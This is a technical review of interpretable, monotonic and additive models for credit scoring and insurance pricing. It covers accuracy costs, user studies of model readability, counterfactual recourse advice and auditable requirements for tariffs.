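The practical way to test a black box already in use is to raise one input slightly and see which way the score moves. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, ran this test on models that predicted default among 458,913 American Express customers. The score from an unconstrained boosting machine with 188 inputs moved opposite to the expected direction in 9.1% to 15.2% of tests, depending on the customers and inputs tested. The constrained models' scores never did.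 A supervisor with a price calculator could run the same test on an insurer, but, like the calculator test for interactions, it can only disprove a claim of monotonicity.

### What the constraints cost

Koklev compared boosting machines with and without monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets, using XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Koklev defines the price of monotonicity as the percentage by which the constraints lower AUC. To check that the constraints mattered, Koklev also trained XGBoost with every direction reversed, so that, for example, a higher income had to raise the predicted risk.

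| Dataset | Training records | Constrained inputs | AUC lost, expected directions | AUC lost, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | about 4% |
| German loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 2.5% |

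The figures for the expected directions are averages over the three libraries. Individual results ranged from a 0.5% gain, which may be chance, to a 2.9% loss. On the two largest datasets the loss was usually below 0.2%, so an AUC of 0.800 would stay at about 0.798 or higher.

Koklev suggests that constraints lower AUC more when a lender imposes many of them on a moderate amount of data. The Polish results fit this explanation, but five datasets that differ in size, subject and number of constraints cannot confirm it. Another possibility is that some of the 41 assumed directions do not hold for the Polish companies. For these companies, reversing every direction lowered AUC only about 1.6 times as much as imposing the expected directions did, compared with about 100 times for Give Me Some Credit.

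To set a price, a lender also needs accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking of borrowers. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, got 12.9% worse for the Polish companies. This would matter more than the 2.4% loss in AUC to a lender that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities.

There is less evidence from insurance. However, when Richman and Wüthrich penalized a model both for rough predictions and for predictions that moved in the wrong direction, its accuracy on French motor claims barely fell unless the penalty weights were large.

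Tan measured the combined effect of stricter rules on a model's score, which is the average of a ranking measure and the share of defaults among the riskiest 4% of customers. The unconstrained model with 188 inputs scored 0.7829 on randomly held-out customers. A model restricted to the 87 inputs with a usable direction, all of them constrained, scored about 0.014 lower. One limited to 15 summaries of customers' payment and risk histories scored about 0.090 lower. Most of that larger loss comes from discarding information, so these figures don't show the effect of the constraints alone.

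Some of the discarded information has no direction to enforce. Volatility, or how much a customer's monthly figures vary, helps to predict default. But if balances of 100 and 500 become 300 and 500, the customer owes more and the volatility halves. A model that predicts more risk at higher volatility would therefore predict less risk after the extra debt, even if it obeys every constraint on its inputs. Leaving volatility unconstrained in Tan's 15 summaries raised the score by 0.009 to 0.010. An insurer faces the same problem with factors such as the share of a driver's claims from last year, because an additional older claim lowers that share.

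### When the assumed direction is wrong

Motor claims are high for young drivers and rise again in old age, so a constraint that stops the price rising with age will misprice some drivers. Suppose the true relativities at ages 20, 40, 60 and 80 are 1.80, 1.00, 0.90 and 1.40, with equal numbers of drivers at each age. The closest curve that satisfies the constraint, by squared distance, is 1.80, 1.10, 1.10 and 1.10. Drivers aged 80 pay 21% too little and those aged 60 pay 22% too much, and more data would not correct either error.

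Koklev recommends leaving age unconstrained unless charts of the unconstrained model support a single direction. An insurer could also require the curve to fall until age 60 and allow it to rise after that. The law may require a different constraint, such as Regulation B's floor on the points for elderly applicants' age.

However, a pattern in the data does not always prove an assumption wrong. In the Taiwanese credit card data, the default rate rises with the length of the latest payment delay up to three months, then falls at four. Chen and Ye argue that the fall is misleading. Lenders may pass long-overdue debts to aggressive collectors, and customers with a record of default may be missing from the data because nobody gives them credit. Their unconstrained additive model learned falling curves for several months' delays, and their constrained model was just as accurate without those falling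 curves.

They could not test either explanation because the dataset contains nothing about collection. If collectors do recover the money and the lender keeps using them, the fall in risk is real and the constrained model overstates these customers' risk. A constraint also does not restore a rise that is missing from the data. The constrained curve was almost flat beyond two months, which Chen and Ye consider wrong.

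### Charging customers more for improving

Constraints can be justified even where they make predictions slightly worse. Tan calls them "normative rather than statistical", meaning that a lender rejects any model that breaks them, however accurate. Chen and Ye argue from fairness that people should have a chance to improve their standing, so recent behaviour should count for more than old behaviour, and that a worse act should never lead to a better result. They also warn that if waiting another month to pay improves the score, borrowers who find out will wait, and the mistake may never show up in the data because few people remain in the category with the worse score.

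Fairness also matters when companies explain their decisions. The Court of Justice suggested that a company might tell people how different data would have changed the result. To do this accurately with the additive credit model above, a lender would have to tell the applicant that paying a month later would have helped, which it could hardly do.

The argument is strongest for things customers can change, such as late payments, claims and mileage, and weak for age, which they can't. People can also disagree about what counts as improvement. A driver who moves from the city to a village has not behaved any better, but an insurer may still have good evidence that claims will fall.

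Even a monotonic tariff can raise a customer's premium after a year without claims, because monotonicity describes the effect of changing one factor while the others stay fixed, and several factors can change in a year. Suppose a year without claims lowers a premium of 500 by 2%, while the ageing of the car raises it by 3%. The customer pays about 505. The insurer kept its promise, because the premium would have been higher after a claim, but the customer can see this only if the insurer also quotes that higher price.

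## Whether people understand models that meet the requirements

A validator can check all six requirements without talking to anyone who will read the tariff. But finding out whether readers understand it takes experiments with people. The answer also depends on who the readers are, which is why Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability relative to a particular user. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and their participants were online workers and data scientists, who may read a tariff differently from actuaries, supervisors or policyholders.

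### Few factors and visible coefficients

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two factors (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients (such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot) or only its predictions. The models made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

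In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw two coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict. A short, visible model clearly helps with this ability, which Lipton described as simulatability.

Showing people the model's coefficients did not help them decide when to trust it. Participants who saw a model with two visible coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than participants who used an eight-factor black box, although they said they were slightly more confident in it. On average, both groups would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

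The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued each bathroom as highly as 350 square feet of floor space, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients could have noticed this, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see them. The result was the same in the second experiment, which used apartment prices typical of the whole United States.

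Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. The disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared in the third experiment, when participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It also disappeared in the fourth experiment, when a red message warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

An underwriter could make the same mistake with a 20-year-old applicant who claims 40 years of driving experience. Each relativity in the table looks reasonable, but the combination is absurd. An insurer could have underwriters write down a rough price before they open the tariff, and could flag rare combinations automatically.

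People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the least accurate price estimates of their own. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned tests. It should still concern insurers, because the Actuarial NAM's 12 charts for the Belgian data are far more to take in than eight numbers.

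The eight-factor model also had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms. This made statistical sense, because the model already included the number of bedrooms, but people may have taken it for an error. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of using more factors from that of a coefficient with an unexpected sign.

The result for sparsity was different in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), where people used explanations to judge which model was more accurate. The number of features had no detectable effect on their success, and the simplest explanation method, a linear model, worked best. A short list of factors may therefore help someone work out a price without helping them judge whether the tariff is good.

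### The effort of reading curves

Additive models take more effort to read than a list of coefficients. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) measured that effort by counting the sections of each curve between turning points, so a U-shaped age curve has two. Participants studied charts of a house-price model, redrew some of them from memory, and calculated how changing one factor would affect the prediction.

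To continue, volunteers had to score at least 80% on a chart-reading test after a refresher on line and bar charts. Only 305 of 1,318 passed in the first study and 398 of 1,858 in the second. All the volunteers were workers with long records of approved tasks. An insurer that sends policyholders a set of curves should expect many of them to misread the charts.

Abdul and colleagues found that reading time rose with the number of charts. In the formula they fitted to the logarithm of reading time, a typical curve added about as much as two straight lines on separate charts, or nearly three marks on a shared bar chart. They recommend drawing curves only for the factors that need them and putting the rest in one bar chart. They found that this combination could reduce the reader's effort without losing accuracy, or improve accuracy without adding effort. Their measure does not cover the heatmaps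 an insurer would use for interactions.

We can learn little about smoothness from the formula, because the study hardly varied the number of turning points per curve. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) tested smoothness more directly. Its 57 participants rated how much mental effort it took to read curves from a set of 144, and the number of turning points explained 86.4% of the variation in the ratings.

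Turning points and the Actuarial NAM's smoothness penalty can rank curves differently. Of the earlier example curves for ages 23 to 27, the jagged one has two turning points, and the zigzag that never moves by more than 2% has three. The penalty is more than three times as high for the jagged curve, but readers would probably find the zigzag harder to read. A curve that never falls has no turning points, however abruptly it jumps, so this result supports monotonicity at least as much as smoothness. However, the participants rated effort, and people can still misunderstand a curve that is easy to look at.

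Training a model differently can also help people who see only its explanations. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), participants finished a task in an average of 8.00 steps with a black box trained using a penalty meant to improve its explanations, compared with 11.45 steps with an ordinary black box.

### Data scientists and an odd spike

Data scientists probably understand models better than most people. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six examined an additive model from InterpretML, and five examined SHAP charts of a boosting machine.

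The researchers had deliberately replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This made the predictions spike at 38. Only four of the 11 participants expressed any doubt about the spike. One participant with the additive model accepted it, adding "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The participants found 2.5 of the six planted problems on average, yet rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

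This weakens a main argument for readable tariffs, which is that actuaries will spot errors such as the relativity of three millionths for aircraft owners. An actuary may know more about aircraft than these participants knew about incomes in the 1994 census, but making errors visible helps only if the actuary is looking for them.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those given the additive model read the charts more accurately, felt more confident and reported less mental effort than those given SHAP. The two models were about equally accurate, so this is good evidence for reading a model's own curves instead of a post-hoc explanation. Some participants saw charts with scrambled labels, which made the least important factors look the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they had the additive model, but no less willing to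 deploy it.

Few people in either group could say what the score axis on the single-factor charts measured. Only 1.9% described it correctly, and nearly half did not understand it at all. For the additive model, that axis shows the link scale. An insurer could label it with relativities or prices instead, which would probably help.

More experienced participants read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Four years later, Kaur et al. (2024) still described practitioners and lay users as misusing and over-trusting such tools. Researchers are still comparing formats. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), for example, compares how well users understand rules, as in a decision tree, and weights, as in a tariff.

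### Evidence for each requirement

The experiments support some of the six requirements much better than others:

| Requirement | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|
| Visible main effects | Mixed: people predict the model better if it is short, but visible coefficients can distract them from an unusual case |
| Visible interactions | Not tested in these experiments |
| Ranking of factors | Weak: a scrambled ranking reduced confidence in the model but not willingness to use it |
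| Sparsity | Mixed: helps people predict a visible model, with no detectable help in choosing the more accurate one |
| Smoothness | Indirect: curves with fewer turning points take less effort |
| Monotonicity | Indirect: a curve that never falls has no turning points |

An insurer could fill the largest gap by testing its own actuaries. It could plant an error in a tariff, such as an interaction surface that makes the premium for new cars fall as the driver's record worsens. Half of the actuaries would get the separate charts, and the other half would also get a chart of the combined effect. The share of each group that finds the error would show which presentation works better. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for this kind of test, in which specialists do their real job.

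### What would lower the premium

A policyholder usually has a narrower question than an actuary, namely what to change to pay less. A counterfactual explanation answers it by finding the smallest change to the customer's data that brings the model's prediction down to a target:

find the x′ closest to x such that h(x′) ≤ target

Here x is the customer's data, x′ is the altered version and h is the model. The insurer can do this without revealing the model.

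Fernandes Machado and Huang propose three axioms for such recommendations. Validity means that the model's prediction for the altered customer meets the target. Actionability means that the recommendation changes only things the customer can change. Reliability means that the actual outcome, not just the prediction, is likely to meet the target. They care about reliability partly because people are much less willing to trust an algorithm after seeing it make one mistake.

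They tested the idea on 57,832 real flood insurance claims from Florida. A boosting machine used 11 characteristics to predict the loss ratio, which is the damage as a share of the insured value. Owners could change three of them: whether the building is raised, the type of basement, and where they keep their belongings. One owner had a predicted loss ratio of 0.46 and a target of about 0.41.

| Recommended change | Predicted loss ratio | Upper bound (80% confidence) |
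|---|---|---|
| Raise the building | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Move some belongings upstairs | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Do both | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Raise the building and have a finished basement | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Every recommendation is valid, but each has an upper bound above the target. Moving belongings upstairs cuts the prediction by a third, but its upper bound is still higher than the original prediction. No recommendation could pass the reliability rule on these data, so the researchers chose those with the lowest upper bounds.

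The last row has the lowest bound, but a homeowner would be right to doubt that a finished basement reduces flood damage. The model may have learned some other difference between houses with and without one. Fernandes Machado and Huang acknowledge that their method assumes, without checking, that the associations are causal.

### What the reliability rule measures

Fernandes Machado and Huang calculate the upper bounds using conformal prediction. They set aside 30% of the data and measure how far each actual outcome lies from its prediction, relative to the usual spread for similar customers. They find the relative distance that covers 80% of these cases, multiply it by the spread expected for the new customer, and add the result to the prediction. A recommendation passes if this upper bound does not exceed the target.

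The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Under it, at most 20% of all customers can both fit an accepted profile and end up above the target. If 40% of customers fit an accepted profile, at least half of them must meet the target. But if only 20% fit one, all of them could miss it. The guarantee also applies to customers drawn at random, whereas the search deliberately picks profiles with low predictions.

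The second dataset has 98,058 synthetic policies that imitate a Canadian scheme in which a device records how people drive. A Poisson GLM with nine factors predicts claim frequency. One driver travelled mostly in the evening rush hour, braked and accelerated sharply, and had a predicted frequency of 22%, compared with a target of 20%.

| Recommended change | Predicted frequency | Upper bound (80% confidence) |
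|---|---|---|
| Stop sharp acceleration | 18% | 35% |
| Stop sharp acceleration and braking | 12% | 24% |
| Stop sharp braking and rush-hour driving | 10% | 20% |
| Stop both, and drive in the morning rush hour instead | 7% | 18% |

Only the last two recommendations pass. Across 1,000 drivers and four search methods, between 0.2% and 3.8% of the recommendations passed. Those that passed changed 2.7 factors on average and lowered the predicted frequency by 61%, compared with 1.4 factors and 26% for the unrestricted ones. The reduction is larger mostly because the rule requires the upper bound to fall below the target, which can happen only if the prediction is well below the target.

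The rule is probably too strict a test of whether a change would lower a customer's premium, so these low percentages do not show that almost all the advice was bad. A premium depends on the customer's underlying risk, but Fernandes Machado and Huang note that their bound concerns observed claims, and a single driver's claims in one year are mostly luck. If a driver's true claim frequency were 12%, the chance of a year without claims would be about 89%. The recommendation that predicts 12% still fails, because its upper bound is 24%.

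The customer also asked about the price, which the insurer sets with the model. A valid recommendation therefore lowers the next bill even if the driver has just as many accidents. Unreliable advice costs the insurer money first, because the insurer gives discounts for changes that do not reduce claims. The customer may lose the discount later, when the insurer refits the model.

### Would the six requirements answer this customer?

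The driving model already comes close to meeting the listed requirements, since a GLM has visible effects and this one has only nine factors. If it has no interactions, a customer can work out its predictions with a calculator. Stopping sharp acceleration multiplies the predicted claim frequency by 18/22, or 0.82, and stopping sharp braking multiplies it by 12/18, or 0.67. The insurer could tell every driver that smoother braking cuts expected claims by a third. With a black box, the reduction might differ from one driver to the next.

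But the insurer can answer one customer without a readable model. The driver can change three factors, which have 4, 2 and 2 possible values, so there are 15 alternatives to the driver's current habits. A computer can price all 15 with any model and list the cheapest.

The requirements affect the quality of the advice in different ways. Monotonicity ensures that a further improvement never raises the price. Smoothness would reward partial improvement, but the driving model records only whether a driver had at least one sharp acceleration per 1,000 miles, so someone who cuts them from ten to two saves nothing. Sparsity can work against the customer. In the earlier example, an insurer that stopped asking about garages also removed the 17% discount for getting one.

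None of the six requirements distinguishes what a customer can change from what they cannot. Someone has to decide, and the decision is often debatable. Fernandes Machado and Huang treat the age of the car, the region and the credit score as fixed, although people buy newer cars, move house and repair their credit. They also warn that some customers may be unable to afford a change that others can make, such as raising a house on stilts.

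Age is the clearest case of a factor nobody can change. In the four-cell tariff, a young driver with a powerful car pays 1,350 and can reduce that to 900 by switching to an ordinary one. A young driver who already has an ordinary car pays 900, against 500 for an experienced driver, and has nothing left to change, so a method that satisfies the actionability axiom cannot recommend anything. The tariff's relativity of 1.8 for young drivers explains the price, but this customer can only wait for it to fall.

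Attribution charts mix factors that owners can act on with factors they can't. For a second house in the flood data, six of the ten entries on the SHAP list were things the owner could not change or could not know before a flood. The four changeable entries added up to about −0.002, so the list did not show that the predicted loss ratio could fall from 0.40 to 0.17.

It is sensible to leave fixed factors out of the recommendations, but the explanation should still include them, because customers may want to contest a price as well as lower it. If the insurer has recorded the wrong date of birth, a 45-year-old customer will notice the error on seeing a surcharge for young drivers, but not from advice about cars.

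## Testing one model against the whole list

An auditor can use a requirement only if a model can fail it. For example, "the curves should be smooth" is too vague to test, so it needs a specific limit, such as "one more year of car age changes the premium by at most 5%". The table states all six requirements in this form, with example numbers. The row on readers is an addition to the list by Laub and colleagues, because without it a tariff could pass the audit and still confuse the people who use it.

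| Statement that can fail | Test | Threshold | Who sets it | Proved or observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main effects:** each factor has one curve, the same for every customer, and the charts add up to the price | Recompute prices from the charts; check that every row and column of each surface averages zero | Rounding error | Validators | Proved, if the price formula is the sum of the charts |
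| **Interactions:** every joint effect is on a listed surface of two factors | Read the terms in the model file, or vary a third factor in a price calculator | No unlisted effect | Validators or supervisor | Proved from the file; observed with a calculator |
| **Importance:** the same five factors come top on the policies in force on a stated date | Refit on 20 resampled portfolios | 18 of 20 refits | Insurer (California law fixes the order itself) | Observed |
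| **Sparsity:** the tariff has few terms and needs each one | Count the terms; remove each in turn and refit | 15 terms, and a minimum gain from each | Insurer, unless the law lists the permitted factors | Count proved; gain observed |
| **Smoothness:** one more unit of a factor changes the premium by at most a stated percentage | Add up the largest steps in every chart that contains the factor | 5% per year of car age | Insurer | Proved if the total is within the limit; otherwise observed |
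| **Monotonicity:** the premium never falls as a listed factor worsens | At every step, add the change in the curve to the steepest fall on each surface | No falls | Actuaries choose the factors and directions | Proved for an additive model |
| **Readers:** the people who use the charts find planted errors | Experiment with those people | A share who must succeed | Insurer, ideally with the supervisor | Observed |

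A proved pass covers every combination of rating factors, including ones that no customer has yet, while an observed pass covers only the policies and refits that somebody tried. Neither remains valid after the insurer refits the model. In most rows the insurer also sets its own pass threshold, which is acceptable only if it records the threshold before seeing any results.

### The Actuarial NAM's result

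Laub and colleagues published a model of claim frequency for the Belgian motor data. Against the table, it does as follows:

| Requirement | What the published model offers | What the result rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | Seven curves | Construction, but a penalty separates the curves from the surfaces |
| Interactions | Five surfaces, all plotted | Construction, with the same weakness |
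| Importance | The variance of all 12 terms | One calculation on the final model; stability not tested |
| Sparsity | 12 terms out of 66 possible curves and surfaces | Judgement, from plots of variances and validation losses |
| Smoothness | Six numeric curves without visible jaggedness | A penalty, then a look at the plots; surfaces and premium changes not tested |
| Monotonicity | Predicted frequency rises with bonus-malus level | Construction |
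| Readers | Nothing | Not tested |

An auditor could pass the model on the two visibility requirements once somebody had purified the five surfaces. The pass on monotonicity also depends on the sign of the bonus-malus curve's weight, which a validator should check. In the printed formula, the model multiplies its curves and surfaces by fitted weights before adding them up. The ordering rules apply to the values on the curve but not to its weight, and a negative weight would turn a rising curve into a falling one. The published curve rises, so this check is probably a formality. The weights also affect the ranking of factors, because a weight of 2 quadruples the variance of a term.

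The other four rows remain undecided. None is a failure, because Laub and colleagues set no thresholds the model could have missed.

The audit also covers only part of a price, because the model leaves out claim severity. If an insurer fitted a second additive model for severity, also with a logarithmic link, it could add the two models' matching charts and audit the combined set for the pure premium. Limits on yearly changes would have to apply to the combined charts.

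Auditors should also ask which parts of each chart are based on data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) plotted the data points over the surfaces of a similar additive model and found steep slopes where there were no data. An insurer could shade the cells that contain no policies, so that readers don't mistake the model's guesses there for actual experience.

### How accurate it is

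Laub and colleagues compared seven models by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The simulated data are the two sets of claim sizes they used to test variable selection.

| Model | Belgian claims (hundredths) | Simulated, low noise | Simulated, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial NAM | 37.88 | 1.65 | 4.25 |
| Neural network | 37.95 | 2.16 | 4.86 |
| LocalGLMnet | 37.97 | 2.10 | 4.72 |
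| Gradient boosting machine | 37.98 | 1.72 | 4.57 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 38.01 | 1.80 | 4.45 |
| GLM | 38.03 | 2.64 | 5.17 |
| GAM with splines | 38.40 | 1.69 | 4.28 |

The simulations favoured the Actuarial NAM's additive form. The spline GAM, which has the same form and went through the same selection of terms, scored within 0.04 of it at both noise levels. Most of the Actuarial NAM's advantage over the plain neural network therefore came from the additive form and the choice of terms, and little came from using neural networks for the curves. Laub and colleagues removed the most extreme claims (0.8% of the low-noise data and 4% of the high-noise data) before splitting the data, so the scores do not show how well any model handles them.

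On the Belgian data, the Actuarial NAM also had the lowest average absolute error, but that is a poor measure for claim counts. About 11% of the policies had a claim, so a model that predicted no claims for anyone would have an average error only a little above 0.11, compared with 0.216 for the Actuarial NAM.

The log-likelihoods are a better guide, though they are close. The Actuarial NAM and the GLM differ by only 0.15, about 0.4% of the score. The spline GAM ranks last, which is odd because a spline can always reproduce a straight line where one fits best. This suggests that the GAM was poorly tuned.

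All these figures come from a single split of the data. Laub and colleagues averaged ten networks to choose the rating factors, but they report one score for the final model, and their appendix has no repeated runs.

*Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) also compares models on the same 163,212 policies, and its results give an idea of how much such scores vary. It used six different test sets and averaged three training runs for each network. Its scores are deviances, so the table shows half of each gap to make them comparable with the log-likelihoods above. A negative number means the model beat the GLM.

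| Gap to the GLM (hundredths) | Average over six test sets | Range over six test sets | Laub and colleagues' test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting machine | −0.10 | −0.13 to −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Plain neural network | +0.04 | −0.05 to +0.17 | −0.08 |
| Network that corrects a boosting machine | −0.15 | −0.21 to −0.08 | |
| Actuarial NAM | | | −0.15 |

In the 2023 comparison, the plain network lost to the GLM on five of the six test sets, but it beat the GLM in Laub and colleagues' comparison. The gap between the network and the GLM had a standard deviation of about 0.07 across the six sets. The Actuarial NAM led the neural network by about the same amount, so that lead could easily be luck. The Actuarial NAM's lead over the GLM looks more solid because it matches the best black box's average lead in the 2023 comparison. However, the GLM in the 2023 comparison was probably harder to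 beat, because its age bands and other groupings came from a GAM with interactions.

Repeating the whole procedure on six splits, with several random starts on each, would settle most of this.

### The claimed trade-off with accuracy

*Interpretable Machine Learning* calls the choice between accuracy and interpretability a false dichotomy, partly because of how people build models in practice. They fit a model, look at it, find problems in the data and fit again, and a readable model makes the problems easier to find. A benchmark on fixed data doesn't capture this gain. The survey illustrates the argument with cases such as COMPAS but doesn't measure the gain. The argument also depends on people noticing the problems, and most of the data scientists who saw the spike at age 38 did not question it.

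The survey's other argument does apply to benchmarks. Many different models often predict almost equally well on tables of meaningful variables, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable.

Recent benchmarks partly support this. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested an untuned additive spline model with pairwise surfaces on 300 tabular datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting numbers and seventh of 32 at predicting classes. They also summarise an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, in which additive models were competitive with black-box models on 20 datasets.

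In a further test, Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a region from the training data and had the models predict outcomes inside it, much as an insurer has to price a kind of customer it has never covered. They scored the additive model and LightGBM, a boosting machine, by the share of variation in the outcome that each explained. The additive model's score fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of 22 datasets, and the median difference between the two drops was 0.12. The team excluded 18 other datasets, mostly because neither model could predict them.

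But their model uses every pair of variables. On the Belgian data it would need 66 charts, compared with 12 for the Actuarial NAM. Its ranking is evidence that the additive form loses little accuracy, but it doesn't show how accurate a short tariff would be.

Other results show large losses. *XNNTab* (2025) compares readable models with XGBoost on seven classification datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. Logistic regression trailed by 0.015 on one dataset and by 0.616 on another. A single decision tree trailed by at most 0.19, and the paper's own network, which it classes as fully interpretable, trailed by at most 0.064. The loss therefore depends on the data and on which readable model is used. One reason, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), is that additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many variables dominate. Such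 interactions do not seem to dominate in motor claims, because on the French data a network limited to interactions between pairs of variables predicted better than a transformer without that limit.

*Bridging transparency and predictive power* (Luteijn, Tam and Fan, 2026) provides the most useful insurance evidence. It models 273,402 American life insurance claims using six factors, and tests the models on a random fifth of the data and separately on the two latest years. The scores measure the improvement in deviance over a published mortality table, so higher is better.

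| Model | Random test set | Latest two years |
|---|---|---|
| GLM without interactions | 0.0466 | 0.0373 |
| GAM without interactions | 0.0469 | 0.0368 |
| GAM with interactions that XGBoost detected | 0.0545 | 0.0410 |
| XGBoost, starting from the GAM's predictions | 0.0563 | 0.0436 |
| GLM with automatic boosted corrections | 0.0516 | 0.0323 |

The GAM with interactions captured about 80% of XGBoost's gain over the plain GAM on the random test set and 62% on the later years. Luteijn and colleagues conclude that, with this much data, there is a trade-off between accuracy and transparency. The boosted corrections outperformed the plain GLM on the random test set but did worse than it on the later years. Laub and colleagues used only a random split, and this result shows the risk of judging a tariff that way.

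Yet the XGBoost model they call a black box passes the tests for visible effects. They limited its trees to a depth of two, so it contains only main effects and pairwise interactions, and anyone could print it as six curves and 15 surfaces. The remaining gap between it and the GAM comes entirely from the GAM having fewer and smoother charts, not from its additive form.

That explains much of the disagreement. On insurance data, an additive form with pairs loses little or no accuracy, and monotonicity also loses little where the assumed directions are right. Sparsity and smoothness do reduce accuracy, and the insurer decides by how much. *BAM* reports a similar result on six datasets. Its simple surfaces predict about as well as standard GAMs and nearly as well as models with free-form surfaces, and accuracy depends on how many components a reader is willing to inspect. Simple models can also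 take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found significantly longer training times for methods that search explicitly for sparse models.

### When the requirements conflict

**Smoothness against fit.** Laub and colleagues chose the strength of their smoothing penalty by validation loss, which favored fit over smoothness whenever the two conflicted. Always favoring smoothness would be no better. In the life insurance data, mortality drops sharply once the sum insured reaches $100,000, apparently because American insurers often check applicants for smaller policies less thoroughly. A strong penalty would blur that drop and undercharge people insured for just under $100,000, so a pricing team should list the drop as an exception before fitting any model.

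**Sparsity against visible interactions.** People who have just passed an insurer's medical checks die less often than others of the same age, and the difference fades over the years. Luteijn and colleagues found this pattern in policies above $100,000 but hardly at all in smaller ones. Leaving out the surface for sum insured and policy duration would shorten the tariff by one chart. Suppose the four groups below are equally large:

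| Deaths per 10,000 people a year | True rate | Best model without the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Small policy, early years | 10 | 8.9 |
| Small policy, later years | 10 | 11.1 |
| Large policy, early years | 6 | 7.1 |
| Large policy, later years | 10 | 8.9 |

Every rate is now wrong by at least 11%, and the rate for new large policies is 19% too high. The shorter tariff still passes both visibility tests because its charts add up exactly to the price, but the charts can't show an interaction that the model has left out.

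A limit on the number of charts therefore needs a second limit, on how much leaving out a surface can change prices. For example, the second limit could be that omitting a surface must not move the price of any group with more than 1,000 policies by more than 3%. A team that cannot meet both limits can simplify the surface. Here, two duration curves, one for policies below $100,000 and one for the rest, would replace a heatmap.

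When many models perform almost equally well, a readable one is likely to exist, but any one model's ranking of factors is somewhat arbitrary. Refitting won't reveal this if the selection procedure always picks driver's age over years with a licence, because the ranking will look stable.

The team can deal with this by writing down which of two close substitutes it will use and why, perhaps because one is easier to verify. A supervisor can ask the insurer to fit the alternative tariff once and report which customers' prices would change.

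### Fixing the order of the rules

Suppose a team has agreed on at most 15 charts, a change of at most 8% per year of driver's age and the same top five factors in at least 18 of 20 refits. Among the models that pass, it will take the one with the lowest validation loss. Five candidates come back, and bonus-malus level raises the price in all of them:

| Candidate | Validation loss (hundredths) | Charts | Largest change per year of age | Refits with the same top five |
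|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.85 | 40 | 6% | 19 of 20 |
| B | 37.90 | 14 | 12% | 19 of 20 |
| C | 37.93 | 14 | 7% | 15 of 20 |
| D | 37.96 | 11 | 6% | 19 of 20 |
| E | 38.05 | 8 | 5% | 20 of 20 |

A has too many charts, B has too large a yearly jump and C has an unstable ranking. That leaves D, which does 0.11 worse than A. If the team had set the limit on yearly changes after seeing the table, it could have picked 12% and chosen B, and no outsider could tell whether 12% was its actual policy or a number picked to let B pass.

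The team also needs to say in advance how much accuracy it will give up, and compared with which model. If the limit is a loss of 0.10 compared with A, the unrestricted model, D is ruled out and no candidate is left. D loses nothing compared with the best model that passes the other rules. Comparing with A is more honest because it shows how much accuracy is lost by applying the rules. If no candidate survives, somebody with the authority to relax a limit has to do so and sign for it.

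A supervisor can use these numbers without setting any of them. It can require the insurer to file its limits before fitting, to keep a later year of claims sealed for the final test, and to submit the rejected models along with the chosen one.
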